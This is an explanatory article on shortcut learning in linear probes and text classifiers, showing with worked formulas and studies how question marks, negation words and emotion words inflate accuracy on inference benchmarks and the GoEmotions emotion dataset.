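# Shortcut learning in emotion classification: how questions, negation words and emotion words inflate probe accuracy

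## What a probe measures and what a shortcut is

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers use probes to test whether activations carry information about some property of a text, such as its grammar, its truth or the emotion it conveys. If a probe can tell angry texts from calm ones by their activations alone, and still does so on texts outside its training data, researchers often conclude that the model represents anger.

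That conclusion can be wrong. Angry texts contain the word "furious" more often than calm texts do, and curious texts contain more question marks, so a probe that detects only the word or the punctuation mark can still score well. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning.

Probing and shortcut learning were both studied before today's large models. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on fixed vectors for single words. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped failures from image recognition, language processing and game playing under the name "shortcut learning". Older names for the problem include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

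### Training and scoring a probe

In a probing experiment, researchers train only the probe and keep the language model's weights fixed. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the model as a frozen feature extractor.

Suppose the label is "curiosity". The experimenter collects texts, some of which human annotators have marked as curious, and runs each one through the model. Every text yields one vector per token at every layer. The experimenter picks a layer, then takes either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. The last token is a common choice because these models process text from left to right, and only the final position can draw on everything before it. This leaves one vector *h* per text, typically with a few thousand entries. Logistic regression then looks for a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* such that

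p(curiosity) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for the curious texts and near 0 for the others. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and w·h measures how far a text's activation extends along it. The probe answers "curiosity" when p is above one half. Last, the experimenter scores the probe on a held-out test set, a random portion of the texts that played no part in training.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, fully describes a typical procedure for training a probe, though the probe predicts whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from a user who wants help, rather than an emotion. Devbunova took last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, at ten layers between the 8th and the 31st. Devbunova then put every entry of the vectors on a common scale, using only the training texts to set the scale, and trained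 a logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights. Five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, checks on the last fifth and rotates, confirmed that the result was stable.

Probes are usually linear because a more flexible classifier could compute too much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's representations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise. A linear probe can still rely on surface features, since a question mark or a fixed layout may be among the easiest features to separate linearly.

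Three scores recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe labels correctly.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the probe's "curiosity" answers are right) and recall (how many of the curious texts the probe finds).
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe scores a random curious text above a random text of the other class, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

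Researchers also use these scores to choose where to probe. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects its layer by cross-validated AUROC. If a surface feature correlates with the labels, this procedure could just as well pick the layer where that feature is easiest to read.

### Cues and shortcuts

The target concept is what the label is meant to represent, here curiosity. A cue is a surface feature of the text that correlates with the label, such as a word, a punctuation mark or length. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by the classifier, that relies on a cue and fails when the cue doesn't predict the target concept. Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish "shortcut opportunities" in a dataset from the rule that a network forms from them. In their best-known example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so grass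 predicts the label "cow", and image classifiers that rely on it fail when the cow stands on a beach.

A question mark is weak evidence of curiosity, since curious people ask questions, and human readers use the mark as evidence too. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in complex language tasks, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. There is a good case for this in emotion data. "Are you out of your mind?" has a question mark but expresses very little curiosity, while "I wonder how they built that" expresses curiosity without one. Still, calling the cue spurious seems a bit too strong. The problem is that researchers want to use the probe's score to support a claim about curiosity, which they can't do if the probe responds to the question mark alone.

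### How much a cue can add to the score

In an invented example, half of 1,000 texts express curiosity. A question mark appears in 70% of the curious texts and in 20% of the rest.

| Invented data | Question mark | No question mark |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 350 | 150 |
| Other | 100 | 400 |

Suppose a dataset has 500 curious texts and 500 others, and question marks appear in 70% of the curious texts and 20% of the others. A rule that labels every text with a question mark "curiosity" correctly classifies 350 curious texts and 400 others, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 75%. If question marks appeared in 45% of the texts in both classes, the same rule would correctly classify 225 curious texts and 275 others. Its accuracy would then be 50%, no better than guessing.

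In general, let π be the share of curious texts, *a* the rate of the cue among them and *b* its rate among the rest. Then

accuracy of the cue rule = π·a + (1 − π)·(1 − b)

With classes of equal size, this reduces to ½ + (a − b)/2, so accuracy depends only on the gap between the two rates. A cue found in 95% of one class and 45% of the other gives the same 75%. If the gap reverses, so that 20% of the curious texts and 70% of the rest have the mark, the rule's accuracy drops to 25%.

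Accuracy is harder to interpret when classes are unequal in size. If only a tenth of the texts are curious and the cue rates stay at 70% and 20%, the question-mark rule scores 79%, which is higher than its score with equal classes but lower than the 90% from answering "other" every time. The rule's AUROC is 0.75 in both cases (counting ties as half), because AUROC does not depend on how common each class is, but its F1 falls from about 0.74 to 0.40.

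Real probes seldom follow a cue and nothing else, so a second formula is more useful in practice. Split the test texts into those where the cue points to the right label and those where it points to the wrong one. If *q* is the share of the first group, and the probe's accuracy is A₁ there and A₀ in the second, then

overall accuracy = q·A₁ + (1 − q)·A₀

In the invented data, the cue is right for 75% of the texts (q = 0.75). A probe that scores 100% on those texts (A₁) and 60% on the rest (A₀) scores 90% overall. If its accuracy within each group stays the same, it scores 80% on a test set where the cue is right only half the time. The inflation is (q − ½)(A₁ − A₀), here ten points. The fifteen-point gap between the probe's 90% and the cue rule's 75% is not the concept's contribution, since a proper curiosity detector would also get right most of the texts that the cue gets right.

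A trained probe can pick up the cue even when the model also encodes curiosity. The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the two classes' average activations as its direction *w*. Suppose curiosity adds a vector *u* to a text's activation and a question mark adds a vector *v*. With the invented rates, the curious texts average *u* + 0.7*v* above the baseline and the others average 0.2*v*, so *w* = *u* + 0.5*v*. The probe's direction therefore includes half of the question-mark vector, however clearly the model encodes curiosity. In general this share is *a* − *b*, the difference between the two rates, and it is zero only when the rates are equal. Real activations don't add up this neatly, and logistic regression weighs directions differently, but it also gains accuracy from *v* whenever *u* alone leaves the class of some texts uncertain.

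Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved the stronger result that a probe may give weight to a cue even if the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly and the cue can add no accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest training text. Logistic regression tends towards such a classifier on separable data. In an invented example, each text has a curiosity signal and a question-mark signal, which is +1 if the text has a question mark and −1 if it doesn't. Ordinary curious texts are at (1, +1) and very curious ones without a question mark are at (3, −1), while incurious texts are at the opposite points, (−1, −1) and (−3, +1). The curiosity signal alone classifies every text correctly with a margin of 1, but adding the two signals with equal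 weight does so with a margin of about 1.41, so a classifier trained to maximise the margin uses both. It then misclassifies a mildly curious text without a question mark, at (0.5, −1).

### Why an ordinary held-out test misses it

A random split gives the training and test sets the same correlations. In the invented data, about 70% of the curious texts in both sets have a question mark, so the question-mark rule scores about 75% on both, with a variation of a point or two for a test set of a thousand texts. A held-out test detects a probe that has memorised its training texts, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that both fit the distribution all the texts came from.

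Geirhos and colleagues show this with stars and moons. They trained a small network on images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images of the same kind very well, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels all fit the original data, so testing on similar images could not have shown which one the network used. A larger dataset does not help by itself, because the correlation usually grows along with it.

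Testing on a second dataset helps only if that dataset breaks the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Texts that express curiosity will probably be full of question marks on another website too. Devbunova argues that earlier probes for test prompts generalised across datasets, but that nearly all of those datasets shared the link between being a test and looking like one.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

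Discussions of shortcuts tend to conflate three claims, none of which implies another: that the dataset contains a cue, that the probe uses it, and that the language model itself uses it.

Counting is enough to show that a dataset contains a cue, without using a language model. Gardner and colleagues offer a simple statistical test for this. In the invented data, 350 of the 450 texts with a question mark are curious, or 78% against 50% overall, a gap of about twelve standard errors. A classifier that uses only words or punctuation measures how well the cues together predict the label. A high score shows that a probe could have relied on those cues, but not that it did. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that a word-counting classifier for harmful requests scored not far below probes that scored above 98%, but its case against the probes rests on the large drops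 in their scores once surface patterns were controlled.

To show that a probe uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue while keeping the target concept fixed, or the reverse, and check how the probe's output changes. Devbunova did this by varying a prompt's style separately from whether it was a test. A probe trained to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user prompts classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the casual prompts. When another model rewrote user prompts as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests too. It also missed every casually worded prompt that stood in for a test. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone, without the rigid layout, had almost no effect, which suggests that the layout was the cue.

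A second probe, trained on data in which layout and label were no longer correlated, cut the 94.5% to 7.2%. So the first probe's failure did not show that the model lacked the distinction, and Devbunova avoids that conclusion. Some other mark of origin may have helped the second probe, because its test texts came from the same four collections as its training texts, and the casual "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset.

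A probe can also rely partly on a cue. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 94.0% on the main test and 60.5% on the misleading requests, while a classifier based on word counts fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probe evidently used more than word counts. Its 34-point drop is consistent with some reliance on the same cues, though the misleading requests may simply have been harder.

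Probe accuracy does not show whether the language model uses what the probe reads, which has to be tested on the model's own output. As Belinkov points out, the probe is trained separately, and the model's original task plays no part in that training. A model may well encode question marks to predict that an answer comes next, but not use them when asked to name an emotion. A simple check is to delete the question mark. If the model then names a different emotion, its answer depends on the mark. To tie the answer to a particular direction in the activations, researchers have to alter the activations themselves.

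Results from such interventions are mixed. Belinkov's review describes an experiment in which adjusting activations along a probe's gradient improved a model's subject-verb agreement on sentences built to test it, which suggests that the probe had found something the model used. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model relied on the property for its predictions. However, the removal step uses a probe to locate the property, and Kumar and colleagues proved that such a probe may also read a correlated cue. If it does, the procedure deletes parts of the cue as well, so a change in the model's behaviour could come from losing either the property or the cue.

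In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the individual features used by a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, and ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Deleting shared features flipped the model's true-or-false answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The study covers one model and one yes-or-no task. The gap also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and measured flips on the other.

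## Negation words that reveal the answer in inference benchmarks

The standard example of a shortcut in language data comes from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The right label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if it could be true or false. In two large datasets for this task, hypotheses that contain "nobody" or "never" are mostly contradictions, so a classifier can sometimes guess the label without reading the premise.

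The two datasets are SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), with about 570,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 433,000. For SNLI, crowd workers saw a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three new captions (the hypotheses): one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). MultiNLI used much the same procedure, but its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the neutral one adds that she is providing for her family, and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

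### Classifiers that never saw the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network that processes the words in order. Both classifiers did far better than always giving the most common label, although a classifier without the premise should do little better than that.

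| Share of correct answers | Most common label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

(The neural network's MultiNLI scores come from the development set, because the test labels were not public.)

Such a score is a partial-input baseline, meaning that the classifier lacks part of the input the task requires. Researchers have since run the same check on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, by hiding the questions and keeping the answers. Most emotion datasets label a single text, so there is no premise to hide. A similar check for these datasets is the cue-only baseline, the score of a classifier that receives only a list of cues.

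A classifier that reads only the hypothesis can score well even when the dataset has no flaw. Poliak and colleagues tested such classifiers on ten datasets, and on six they beat always guessing the most common label. One of the six is about whether the participants in an event have certain properties. Their neural network scored 86.6% on it, higher than the best published system that read both sentences. The dataset's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without the premise, so the network had learned something true about experts and campaigns. In SNLI, by contrast, the words that give away the label mostly reflect how people wrote the hypotheses.

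Words other than negations also give away the answer. Gururangan and colleagues found "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" among the strongest signs of contradiction, along with "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral ones add detail ("tall", "because") and tend to be longer. New classifiers can still learn these cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top contradiction features of a hypothesis-only model.

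A reliable cue adds little to accuracy if it is rare. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) counted words in about 134,000 SNLI pairs. "Nobody" appeared 592 times, in less than half a percent of the pairs, and 93% of those uses were in contradictions. Answering "contradiction" whenever "Nobody" appears and guessing otherwise would therefore beat pure guessing by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The 67% accuracy comes from many cues together. Negation probably became the standard example because it is easy to see.

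To measure how much the cues inflated full systems' scores, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into those that fastText got right ("Easy") and those it got wrong ("Hard"). The best system they tried scored 93.4% on the Easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the Hard ones, for 86.5% overall. If the hypotheses contained no cues, fastText would be right about a third of the time instead of 67%. If the full system's accuracy in each group stayed the same, it would then score about 80% overall, so the cues inflated its score by roughly seven points.

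This estimate is rough because the Hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons. They also contain cues. Many contradictions with "no" are among the Easy pairs, so in the Hard set the word mostly appears with the other two labels. The Hard set is therefore an anti-shortcut test set, where the cues point to the wrong label, and a system that followed the same cues as fastText would score close to zero on it. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2018 relied heavily on the cues. The 72.7% suggests that the best one also relied substantially on the premise.

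### Measuring the link between a word and a label

Researchers usually rank such words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

This equals log₂ [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]. A value of 0 means the word carries no information about the label, and a value of 1 means the label is twice as common with the word as overall.

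*IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) reports that "tidak" ("not") appears 2,905 times in the part of its Indonesian dataset written by non-experts, and that 2,319 of those appearances (79.8%) are in contradictions. Contradictions make up 4,952 of the 14,728 pairs (33.6%). The first percentage is 2.37 times the second, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 1.25, close to the 1.24 in the paper.

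With three classes of equal size, PMI cannot exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, reaches this maximum and outranks "tidak", although it is nearly useless to a classifier. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing PMI. The rare word's counts become 105, 100 and 100, which lowers its PMI to about 0.05.

### Where the negation words come from

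The usual explanation is that negating the premise is the quickest way to write a contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions, such as "Nobody is in a pool", written for a caption about a boy in a large pool. The workers seem to have thought of this themselves, since the example of contradiction in SNLI's guidelines, about pets sitting on a couch, contained no negation. However, the guidelines' example of entailment did contain "animals" and "outdoors", two words that later became cues.

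IndoNLI allows a partial test of this explanation, because two groups wrote its hypotheses: 27 computer science students, who were the lay writers, and five of the paper's authors, who were the experts. In the lay data, the three words with the highest PMI for contradiction are all negation words, counting "apapun" ("anything") as one, as Mahendra and colleagues do. In the expert data, only "tidak" ("not") is still in the top three, with a PMI of 0.84, and the other two words mean "less" and "established". The best hypothesis-only classifier scored 59.8% on the lay test set and 46.0% on the expert one. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 36.7% and 34.9%, respectively.

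So the writing process does seem to matter, though the comparison doesn't show which part of it. The experts had more experience, but unlike the lay writers, they also had to record which linguistic phenomena each pair involved and spread their pairs across them. The classifier had trained only on lay hypotheses, so it may have missed cues peculiar to the experts, as Mahendra and colleagues acknowledge. "Tidak" still tops the expert list, with 62% of its appearances in contradictions. Some of the link between negation and contradiction may come from the task itself, since denying a statement is the most direct way to contradict it.

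Proebsting and Poliak replaced the human writers with language models. They gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifiers scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. In Mistral's hypotheses, 94% of the uses of "not" were in contradictions. In GPT-4's, the words that most often gave away the answer were "swimming" and "pool", and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times. The instructions therefore led to strong cues with both human writers and models, but whether those cues were negations depended on the writer. Emotion datasets written by a language model could have the same problem.

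Testing on a second dataset did not guard against these shortcuts either. The BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than its score on SNLI, because the two datasets evidently share many cues.

Some newer datasets come with a hypothesis-only check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two models that saw only the hypotheses. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the paper concludes that simple cues are not a problem. However, a model without a premise might naturally answer "neutral" nearly every time, which would give an average F1 of about 17% on three equal classes even if the hypotheses were full of cues. Training a classifier on the hypotheses alone is a stricter check.

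### Mirroring the word "not"

A related result from 2019 concerns the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The alternative, that they all do, would support the opposite claim.

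In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on this task 20 times. Its median accuracy was 71.2%, and its best run reached 77%, three points below untrained people. This seemed too good for a model that had only 1,210 training items and lacked much of the knowledge the arguments require.

Niven and Kao looked for cues in the warrants and described each one by two numbers. Coverage is the share of items in which the cue appears in exactly one of the two warrants. Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the correct one. For "not", coverage was 0.64 and productivity 0.61. A rule that picks the warrant with "not" where it can and guesses elsewhere has

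accuracy = ½ + coverage × (productivity − ½)

which comes to 57%. On the test set alone, productivity was only 0.52 and coverage 0.77, so the rule would score between 51% and 52%. "Not" was the strongest single cue in the dataset, but it cannot explain a score of 77% by itself.

BERT must have combined the negation cue with other cues. When Niven and Kao removed the claims and reasons and trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run reached 71%. Adding the reasons back raised the best score by four points, and adding the claims raised it by two. Niven and Kao took these six points to account for the rest of the 77% that BERT reached with all three parts. This sum is unreliable because it uses only the best of many runs. The median score was lower with reasons and warrants than with warrants alone.

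The mirrored test set is much better evidence. For every item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, but with the reason and both warrants unchanged. The copy of the Google item claims that Google is a harmful monopoly, so the right warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to it. A classifier that looks only at the reason and warrants gives the same answer to the original and the copy, so it gets exactly one of them right and scores 50%, whatever words it relies on. The word "not" appears as often as before, but its productivity is now exactly one half.

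On this test set, BERT's median accuracy fell to 50.5% and its best run reached 53.3%, so it had made almost no use of how the claim fits the warrant. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for these trained classifiers, but BERT might still have learned the task from better data.

Mirroring also has limits. It worked here because the dataset's designers had written every alternative warrant to support the opposite claim. It also leaves combinations of cues intact, such as a "not" in both the claim and the warrant. BERT scored above chance when Niven and Kao trained it on mirrored data, which they attribute to such combinations.

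### Negations that readers can ignore

In other benchmarks, a classifier can score well by ignoring negation. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, call a negation unimportant if removing it leaves the correct answer unchanged. They checked the negations in seven benchmarks by hand, counting prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less" as well as words. Negations were unimportant 97.7% of the time in QNLI, which asks whether a text answers a question, and 97.4% of the time in QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing.

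The benchmark closest to emotion classification is SST-2, which labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In SST-2, 63% of the negations were unimportant. For example, "unrelenting wretchedness" would still be negative without the "un-".

Scoring all negations together hides failures on the important ones. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had an F1 of 0.93 on SST-2 sentences with negation and 0.94 on those without, so negation appeared to be no trouble. But when Hossain and colleagues separated important negations from unimportant ones, F1 was 0.86 on sentences with important negations and 0.95 on the others. On QNLI the gap was much wider, 0.67 against 0.92, though its exact size is uncertain because only about 20 of the 852 items had important negations.

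Inference data show the opposite pattern, presumably because writers used negation to produce the label they needed. In *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021) removed negations from XNLI, whose English examples were written in the same way as MultiNLI's. The correct label changed in 69% of the English pairs. A multilingual version of BERT often got the original pair right and the version without the negation wrong, even when the correct label stayed the same. A correct answer to a negated sentence is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the negation.

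### Adding negation words to test language models

Large language models can perform inference without special training on SNLI or MultiNLI, so researchers can test them by adding a cue to the text. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added a phrase that is always true and contains a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis in 3,000 MultiNLI pairs, which left the correct labels unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and from 83.9% to 49.7% when the prompt included three solved examples. The drop was smaller, from 81.3% to 58.3%, when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

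The largest fall on Yuan and colleagues' negation test was GPT-4's 34 points. Their tests of sentence structure produced falls of more than 40 points. GPT-3.5, for example, dropped 52 points on pairs in which the hypothesis is a clause of the premise but doesn't follow from it.

Even those 34 points are not all due to negation. In another test, Yuan and colleagues added phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", five times in a row at various places. This lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 67.4%. Google's Gemini-Pro fell from 76.2% to 56.2%, close to the 53.1% it scored with the negation phrases. So the odd additions themselves probably cause much of the drop. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which adding "and false is not true" to MultiNLI hypotheses led to errors that were mostly "neutral" rather than "contradiction". The researchers who ran it suspected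 that the extra words had reduced the overlap between the two sentences, and low overlap is itself a cue for "neutral". GPT-4 and one of the Llama 2 models did answer "contradiction" more often on the negation test, so the negation words probably played some part for these two.

The effect on sentiment was much smaller. When Yuan and colleagues added the same negation phrases to SST-2 sentences, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 8 points across eight models, with GPT-4 dropping from 93.0% to 90.2%. The models answered "negative" more often, as one would expect if they treated negation words as a sign of negative feeling.

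These models are all old now, and the newer evidence comes from different tests. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested seven small open models on controlled inference problems with negation. Three of them, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, scored above 85% on every test, while the other four scored below 60% when the two statements concerned different events. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) asked eight models the same questions with and without a negation. The models changed their answers in only 29% to 63% of cases, and the paper reports that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 also often repeated the original answer. Repeating the original answer is the opposite error from treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traces a similar failure in open models to particular attention components that favour the answer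 to the sentence without the negation.

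## Emotion words, questions and negations in the GoEmotions dataset

GoEmotions contains 58,009 Reddit comments that human raters labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Researchers often use it to train and test emotion classifiers, including probes. Many of its labels have their own vocabulary, such as "thanks" in grateful comments, "what" and "why" in curious ones, and "not" in disapproving ones. A classifier could learn these words instead of the emotions, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers learned "nobody" and "never". But Reddit users wrote their comments before anyone labelled them, whereas crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses to fit a label.

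### How the raters labelled the comments

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built *GoEmotions* from comments dated 2005 to January 2019 that were between 3 and 30 tokens long. Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if no two of the first three chose the same emotion. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India. They had a definition and a few examples of each emotion, and they chose one or more emotions that the writer expressed, or "neutral" if they weren't certain of any.

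The raters' definition of curiosity was "a strong desire to know or learn something". Confusion meant uncertainty or a lack of understanding, approval meant having or expressing a favourable opinion, and disapproval meant having or expressing an unfavourable one. These definitions don't mention questions or negations. But the raters saw neither the author nor the subreddit (the forum where the comment appeared), so they had to judge a short comment almost entirely by its wording. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Before training a classifier, Demszky and colleagues discarded labels that only one rater had chosen. *Emo Pillars* (2025) lists low agreement and very unequal emotion frequencies among the dataset's drawbacks, and cites a finding that more labels fit a comment when its context is missing.

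The selection of comments may have strengthened the link between words and labels. Demszky and colleagues trained a pilot model on 2,200 labelled comments, used it to predict the emotions in the rest, and removed some of the comments with the most frequently predicted emotions. This should have given rarer emotions a larger share than they have on Reddit as a whole. But if the pilot model recognised curiosity mainly by question words, the curious comments in the dataset would contain more question words than curious comments usually do. This is speculative because it depends on which features the pilot model used.

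### The words that go with each emotion

To find each emotion's typical words, Demszky and colleagues compared how often a word appears in comments with that emotion and in comments with any other. Suppose a word appears *y* times among the *n* words of the curious comments, and *y′* times among the *n′* words of the others. Leaving out a correction that stabilises the counts of rare words, the measure is

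δ = ln[y / (n − y)] − ln[y′ / (n′ − y′)]

z = δ / √(1/y + 1/y′)

The first line is the log odds ratio, which is zero when the word is equally common in both groups. The second line divides that ratio by its standard error to give a z-score, and Demszky and colleagues treat z-scores above 3 as highly significant. The table lists the top five words for the emotions most relevant here, with their z-scores, and the F1 that BERT reached on each emotion after training on the dataset.

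| Emotion | Most strongly associated words | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | thanks (75), thank (69), for (24), you (18), sharing (17) | 0.86 |
| Curiosity | curious (22), what (18), why (13), how (11), did (10) | 0.54 |
| Confusion | confused (18), why (11), sure (10), what (10), understand (8) | 0.37 |
| Approval | agree (24), not (13), don't (12), yes (12), agreed (11) | 0.36 |
| Disapproval | not (16), don't (14), disagree (9), nope (8), doesn't (7) | 0.39 |

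Four of the five words listed for curiosity are typical of questions. Two of them, "what" and "why", are also listed for confusion, so they distinguish curiosity and confusion from the other emotions better than from each other. The question mark is not listed, probably because the analysis left out punctuation.

The negations "not" and "don't" are among the top words for both disapproval and approval. This is possible because the analysis compares each emotion with all the others together, and comments expressing emotions such as gratitude or love may contain few negations. "Not" could therefore help a probe pick out disapproving comments from the whole dataset, but it might help very little if the probe only has to tell disapproval from approval.

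Negation probably matters for confusion as well. "Sure" and "understand" suggest the opposite of confusion, so they are most likely associated with the label because of phrases such as "not sure" and "don't understand". One example in Demszky and colleagues' paper, which raters labelled as confusion, begins "I'm not even sure what it is" and goes on to ask why people hate it. It has a negation and two question words but no question mark. A classifier that only counts words could learn "sure" as a sign of confusion and then mislabel "I'm sure".

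A word's z-score grows with its frequency as well as its association with the label, so a high z-score doesn't mean that the word predicts the label well. In an invented example, curious comments contain 20,000 words and the others 180,000. A word that appears 20 times in the first group and 90 times in the second is twice as common among the curious comments, and its z-score is 2.8. A word that appears 1,000 and 4,500 times is also twice as common, but its z-score is above 20. Pointwise mutual information has the opposite weakness of favouring rare words. Estimating how much "what" or "not" could add to a probe's accuracy would require the share of comments in each class that contain the word.

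Demszky and colleagues also left out the neutral comments, which account for 26% of all labels. Many neutral comments may be plain requests for information. If so, question words would identify curiosity less reliably in the full dataset, which most probes have to handle, than among the emotions alone.

The evidence is stronger for emotion words. BERT scored best on gratitude, amusement (0.80) and love (0.78), compared with an average of 0.46 over all labels. Demszky and colleagues attribute these high scores to "overt lexical markers". The raters agreed most about gratitude, admiration and amusement, which all have strongly associated words. Their agreement would be high whether "thank you" makes the emotion clear to everyone or the raters looked out for such phrases and chose the label without much thought.

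In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026), word content alone predicts some labels far better than others. Plisiecki represented each comment as a weighted average of fixed word vectors, which ignores word order, and fitted a linear model to the share of raters who chose each emotion. The correlation was 0.45 for gratitude, 0.21 for disapproval, 0.17 for both confusion and approval, and 0.14 for curiosity. These results suggest that gratitude depends on vocabulary much more than curiosity does. They provide little evidence about "what" and "not" because the weighting gives very common words little influence.

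### No audit of question marks or negation

No published study appears to isolate question marks or negation words in GoEmotions or any other emotion dataset, apart from experiments that plant artificial cues in GoEmotions. The claim that these cues inflate the accuracy of emotion probes is therefore inferred from word associations. It is plausible, given how easily other classifiers learned such cues in natural language inference data, but nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

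Shortcut learning could affect studies that train probes on GoEmotions. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) trained linear probes on seven open models with one to nine billion parameters, using the 36,308 training comments that have exactly one label. The probes reached a macro F1 of 0.36 to 0.40 on the 28 labels. Macro F1 averages F1 over the labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. When the researchers instead asked the models to choose from the list of labels, macro F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.29.

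One reason for this gap could be that the probes learned which words tend to go with each label in GoEmotions, which a model that only answers a prompt had no chance to learn. They could equally have learned how the raters distinguish similar emotions, such as annoyance and anger. A cue-only baseline would help separate these explanations, but the main results of Iyer and colleagues don't include one.

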